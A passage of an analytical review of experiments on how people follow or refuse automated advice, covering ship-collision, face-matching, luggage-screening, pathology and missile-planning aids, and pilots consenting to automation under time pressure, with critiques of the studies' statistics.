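Knowing an aid's tendencies can also affect people in ways that are hard to judge. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands described later work on an aid that detects targets automatically. People who knew which way the aid was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. The article presents this as a benefit, although someone who knows that an aid reports too many targets should normally discount some of its reports. Hollands also described a clearer result, that people detected targets much better with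 the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased.

Feedback about people's own trust may help less than facts about the aid. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback designed to calibrate trust did not make people use automated advice more accurately, nor did it add to the benefits of greater transparency.

Most of this evidence comes from people at computers, but in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve American military police soldiers fired real rifles in staged encounters. Their identification aid was 100% reliable in some conditions and 60% in others, and they wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. How much they could see had a significant effect. This suggests that a soldier's need for the aid can change from one encounter to the next, even if the aid stays equally reliable.

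## Laboratory tests of manoeuvre advice and of time pressure

The aids in the identification experiments classified an aircraft or a soldier and left the action to the person. A pilot evading a missile would get advice on how to manoeuvre, and no public experiment seems to have measured how often pilots refuse such advice. In the closest test, American psychologists had students steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision while an aid recommended a left or a right turn. The students refused about a quarter of its correct recommendations, most often when the advice broke a rule they had just learned. They had only seconds to decide, but the deadline never changed, so evidence on the effect of time pressure has to come from experiments with other tasks.

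### Turning left or right to avoid a ship

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report two experiments with this task in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. The students first learned two navigation rules, that the ship with the other on its right must give way and that it should pass behind the other ship. Because the students could not change speed, passing behind normally meant turning right.

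The aid, called Caskade, gave each possible turn three penalties between 0 and 1. One was for passing close to the other ship, one for leaving the original course and one for breaking the rule. It added them up and recommended the turn with the lower total, as in this invented example:

| Penalty | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Passing close | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Leaving the course | 0.2 | 0.7 |
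| Breaking the rule | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Here the aid recommends a left turn even though turning left breaks the rule. If breaking the rule always adds a full penalty point, the aid will recommend a left turn only when the right turn's combined penalty for distance and delay is more than one point higher than the left turn's. That combined difference can be at most two points. A recommendation to turn left is therefore a sign that the right turn is much worse on distance, delay or both.

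Each encounter ran for 16 seconds before the aid gave its recommendation. The student then had 8 seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side. After another 6 seconds, the student saw a score for how well the turn had done on all three counts. The ships' paths varied and sometimes curved, so it was hard to judge by eye how far apart the ships would pass. Of the 40 encounters, 32 required a turn. In the first experiment, the aid recommended the worse turn in four of those 32, which made it 87.5% reliable. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

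### Refusing advice that breaks a rule

In an earlier version of the experiment, which Wickens and colleagues published in 2020, the aid's advice was based on distance and delay but not on the rule. According to Pharmer and colleagues' introduction, students followed the advice 71% of the time, although it was right about 87% of the time. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right but only 63% to turn left. When students rejected the advice, the ships passed less than half as far apart as when students followed it.

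Refusing a left turn may have been reasonable, because the aid had left out the rule. At sea, crews also expect each other to follow the rule, so a ship that turns the wrong way may meet one that is already reacting to the turn it should have made, much as the two aircraft at Überlingen both descended. The simulation probably did not include this danger, since Pharmer and colleagues do not describe the other ship reacting to the student's turn.

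For the first of the 2025 experiments, with 72 students, the researchers built the rule into the aid's calculation and told the students so. The students still preferred advice that agreed with the rule:

| Correct recommendations | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Share the students followed | 61% | 82% |
| Distance between the ships when they followed it | 51 pixels | 63 pixels |
| Distance when they refused it | 43 pixels | 24 pixels |

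On average, separation was only slightly smaller when students refused a left turn, but much smaller when they refused a right turn. They refused left turns more often, so their most common refusal was also the less dangerous one. However, the encounters in which they refused may have differed from the rest, so these figures do not isolate the effect of refusing.

This version of the aid already penalises a left turn for breaking the rule, so a student who rejects its advice for the same reason counts the rule twice.

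Pharmer and colleagues conclude that explaining the rule's role made students more willing to accept left turns. They report 61% compliance with left turns, compared with 48% in the earlier study, and 72% compliance overall, compared with 66%. But their introduction gives the earlier figures as 63% and 71%, and they do not explain the difference. If 63% is correct, compliance with left turns did not rise. The comparison would be weak even with consistent figures, because they changed both the aid's calculation and the instructions, and tested different students. To isolate the effect of the explanation, they would have to give everyone the same aid and explain the rule's role to a randomly chosen half.

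It is also unclear whether the ships passed more safely. The paper's discussion of the first experiment reports an improvement over 2020, but its general discussion says the distances were about the same.

### What the refusals were worth

On average, a student in the first experiment followed 72% of the 28 correct recommendations and 68% of the four wrong ones. The average student therefore refused about 7.8 correct recommendations and 1.3 wrong ones, so only about 14% of refusals were right. If students turned the other way whenever they refused a recommendation, they chose the better turn in 67% of encounters. Always following the aid would have raised this to 87.5%.

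These rates also give a rough idea of how much the aid influenced the students. The students did not record a choice before seeing the advice, so one who ignored the aid and happened to turn the same way still counted as complying. If a student simply obeys in a share *w* of encounters and decides alone in the rest with accuracy *p*, he follows right advice at a rate of *w* + (1 − *w*)*p* and wrong advice at a rate of *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*). The two rates add up to 1 + *w*, so rates of 72% and 68% give a *w* of 40% and a *p* of about 53%.

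On this model, the students followed the aid in two encounters out of five and did little better than chance in the others. The estimate rests on only four wrong recommendations per student and assumes these came in encounters of ordinary difficulty. It may well be too harsh on the students, because Pharmer and colleagues say the aid was only slightly better than unaided people in the earlier study. A group without an aid would have settled the matter, but neither of the 2025 experiments had one.

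### Confidence ratings and harder problems

In the second experiment, 56 students used an aid that was right in 24 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. The researchers made the aid err more often in hard encounters, which they defined as those where a left and a right turn would leave nearly the same distance between the ships.

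| Problem | Aid right | Confidence shown | Students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard (12) | 58% | 65–69% | 64% |

The confidence ratings made no significant difference. Students who saw them followed 75% of the recommendations, and those who did not followed 72%. Students who saw the ratings also did not reject wrong advice more often or trust the aid more. By contrast, instructor pilots using an icing aid had fewer stalls when they could see its confidence.

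The ratings themselves may explain the failure. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, although the aid's real accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%. A student who believed the ratings, and who was right less than 65% of the time on his own, should have followed every recommendation, whatever its rating. The experiment is good evidence that a vague and badly calibrated rating does not help, but it provides little evidence about a better one.

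Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on the aid more when problems were hard, but compliance fell. They infer that the aid's visible mistakes on hard problems reduced trust. But compliance could have fallen even if students had given the advice the same weight on easy and hard problems. A student who ignores the aid and is right on 90% of easy problems will turn the same way as a perfect aid 90% of the time. If he is right on 60% of hard problems, he will agree with an aid that is right on 58% of them only about 52% of the time. Recording each student's answer before showing the advice would have shown whether students rejected the advice more often or their own answers just matched it less often.

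Students followed medium and hard recommendations about as often as the aid was right. Pharmer and colleagues treat this kind of match between compliance and reliability as a goal, but it is a poor goal for people who can't tell which recommendations are wrong. If they follow a random 73% of recommendations that are right 73% of the time, and otherwise turn the other way, they choose correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 73% if they follow every recommendation.

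The passing distances reported for wrong advice are not a sound basis for any conclusion about the harm of following it. Ships passed 56 to 58 pixels apart when students followed wrong advice and only about 21 pixels apart when they refused it, which seems to suggest that following it was safer. Advice counted as wrong in this experiment if it was worse on the total score, so a wrong recommendation to turn left could still produce more distance than turning right, as the rule required. This cannot explain the wrong recommendations to turn right. A right turn already obeys the rule, so if a full point is at stake, the left turn can be better overall only if it leaves more distance. The paper does not explain the figures, which also fit badly with its averages for all encounters, and someone may have swapped the labels.

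### Trust and compliance come apart

At the end of each experiment, students rated how much they had trusted the aid. In the first experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance. In the second, the correlations were 0.59 with the confidence ratings and 0.67 without them, which correspond to 35% and 45% of the variation. The students rated their trust after seeing their scores, so those who had done well by following the aid may have reported more trust.

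Pharmer and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Patton and Wickens that combined earlier experiments. It found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. This is consistent with the result for the 17 Army aviators, whose trust did not predict their use of automation. Changing the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence.

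A busy pilot may accept help from a machine he distrusts, and a student may trust the aid but still turn right, against its advice, because the gap behind the other ship looks safe. So asking pilots in a squadron how much they trust an evasion aid would probably be a poor way to predict which of them will follow its commands.

### Experiments that changed the time available

Rice and Keller make the clearest claim that time pressure leads people to follow machine advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises their 2009 experiment, which used a highly reliable aid. With enough time, people tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure improved their results by discouraging them from overruling good advice.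 The follow-up study varied the difficulty of the search and suggests that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find.

**Face matching.** In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. In the table, the accuracy of first answers is calculated from averages in the paper, and the last column is an estimate that assumes independent errors and counts every change as a move towards the system's answer.

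| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Changed their answer | Gave way when the system disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 45% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 46% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 42% |

People changed their answers more often when they had less time to look. More than half of that increase probably came from their first answers getting worse, which made them disagree with the machine's advice more often. They were only slightly more likely to give way in any one disagreement. Hua and colleagues also note the extra opportunities to change answers, though their paper's title attributes the increase to reliance.

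They had also predicted that people under pressure would accept more of the system's mistakes. On trials where the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial value at a viewing time of 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. This pattern broadly fits the prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

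Whether participants switched to the system's answer depended more on their own certainty than on whether the system was right. They switched in about a third of the trials when their first answer was a guess and in 7% of the trials when they were sure, and these rates were almost the same for right and wrong advice. The photographs were gone by then, so participants could not check the advice against them. Even when they were sure, their first answers were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept the system's answer in those trials too.

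**Luggage screening.** Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, analysed data from 45 novices who searched X-ray images for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its result before the image appeared. The novices with 5 seconds made more mistakes, but the aid did not help them more than it helped those with 10 seconds. Accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

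The aid did change how people searched. When an image contained no weapon, they uncovered less of it before declaring it safe, which suggests that they relied on the aid for some of the checking. This happened at both time limits, and the effect was not significantly stronger under the shorter one.

**Pathology.** In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The researchers measured the weight each expert gave to the AI as

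|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where the three terms are the expert's final estimate, the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

However, the formula counts movement in any direction. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert then says 30%, the measure is 0.25, although the expert has moved away from the AI. The experts gave their two estimates two weeks apart, and hurried estimates are likely to vary more, so part of the increase may be noise.

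In 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment about whether the tumour share was above 25%. These counts are small enough that the countdown could still raise or lower the true rate by about four percentage points. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

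A second paper on the same experts, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), reports that they tended to accept AI advice mainly when it was close to their own earlier estimate, and that the countdown seemed to weaken this tendency. That would fit with experts accepting advice less selectively when hurried. But both papers use the same data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

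**Missile-strike planning.** Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied the task closest to a military decision in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles to missions. They could plan by hand or use software whose plans were always permissible but usually not the best. In one of the two scenarios, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

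The odds of calling the software more often were about twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Performance did not change significantly. The new orders reduced the time and also gave participants a second problem to solve, so they had a reason to call the software again even without a deadline. The number of calls also doesn't measure how much of the resulting plan participants kept.

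Some participants refused to use the software because they did not know how it worked and expected to do better by hand. Several others said afterwards that they should have used it once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. So time pressure can also keep people from using a machine when they have to ask for its help. The best result in the hurried scenario came from a participant who accepted the software's plan as good enough and then improved one pairing.

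### Why the results differ

Time pressure should matter most when it makes a person much less accurate than the machine. Two of these experiments were set up very differently in this respect, as measured by the formula from the first section, which divides the machine's odds of being right by the person's. The luggage figures are approximate because they average the trials with and without the aid.

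| Task | Aid right | People right, with most and least time | Odds that the aid is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 92.3% | 67.6% and 62.8% | 5.7 to 1, rising to 7.1 to 1 |
| Luggage | 85% | 90.4% and 83.7% | 0.6 to 1, rising to 1.1 to 1 |

In the face-matching task, people should have followed the system at every viewing time. The luggage screeners with 10 seconds had more reason to trust themselves than the aid, and with 5 seconds the choice was almost even. Rieger and colleagues therefore suggest that it was sensible not to depend on the aid. This is convincing for the screeners with 10 seconds but less so for those with 5. On the paper's *d′*-like measure, which is less affected by the aid's many false alarms, the aid scored 2.59 and the screeners with 5 seconds scored 1.96, so they could have gained something by following its advice more often.

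Hua and colleagues found further evidence that unaided skill matters. They had first run the experiment with an easier set of faces, and the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant. They think this was because participants were too good at that test without help.

The severity of the time pressure also varied. Rieger and colleagues say that Rice's experiments restricted time much more and may have forced people to depend on the aid. The 5-second limit in luggage screening was still a constraint, mainly on images without a weapon. Screeners who had 10 seconds took about 6.5 on average to clear such an image correctly, but only about 3 to find a weapon. For the pathologists, the researchers calculated that entering an estimate took at least about 7 seconds, but they lengthened the countdown to 10 after people in a trial run complained. The image blurred three quarters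 of the way through the countdown, but the pathologists could still answer after it ended. The countdown raised their average error without AI only from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points.

The measures are not interchangeable either, because people can switch to a machine's answer more often, move an estimate further towards it or call up a plan more often without accepting more bad advice. Acceptance of bad advice matters most for safety, but the two experiments that measured it directly, with faces and with tissue images, had too few errors to show whether it increased.

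Together, these experiments make it likely that people follow a good machine's advice more when they are in a hurry, partly because their own judgment gets worse. They don't establish that hurrying makes people worse at recognising bad advice.

### What no study has tested with pilots

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, varied the time pressure on pilots. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in which the automation proposed actions and waited for their consent. Each descent contained a conflict, either because a controller's clearance included incompatible goals or because the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts and let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They missed conflicts most often when the automation had mishandled the clearance.

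This suggests that time pressure makes pilots worse at catching a machine's mistakes, which the face-matching experiment could not establish. But those pilots had to notice a flaw in how the automation was carrying out an instruction, whereas a pilot evading a missile may immediately disagree with the recommended turn and still have to decide whether to follow it.

No published experiment seems to have given pilots manoeuvre advice that is sometimes wrong and compared their responses under different deadlines, such as four and ten seconds. The icing experiments included urgent problems and wrong advice but did not vary the deadline. The face-matching task limited how long people could look but not how long they could consider the system's answer, whereas a pilot has to judge both the threat and the advice within the same few seconds. None of these laboratory tasks involved fear, g forces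 or years of practice at a particular evasive turn.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 55%, such an experiment would need about 170 wrong recommendations at each deadline, assuming all responses were independent. If each pilot received four at each deadline, it would need at least 43 pilots, compared with 27 in the first icing experiment.
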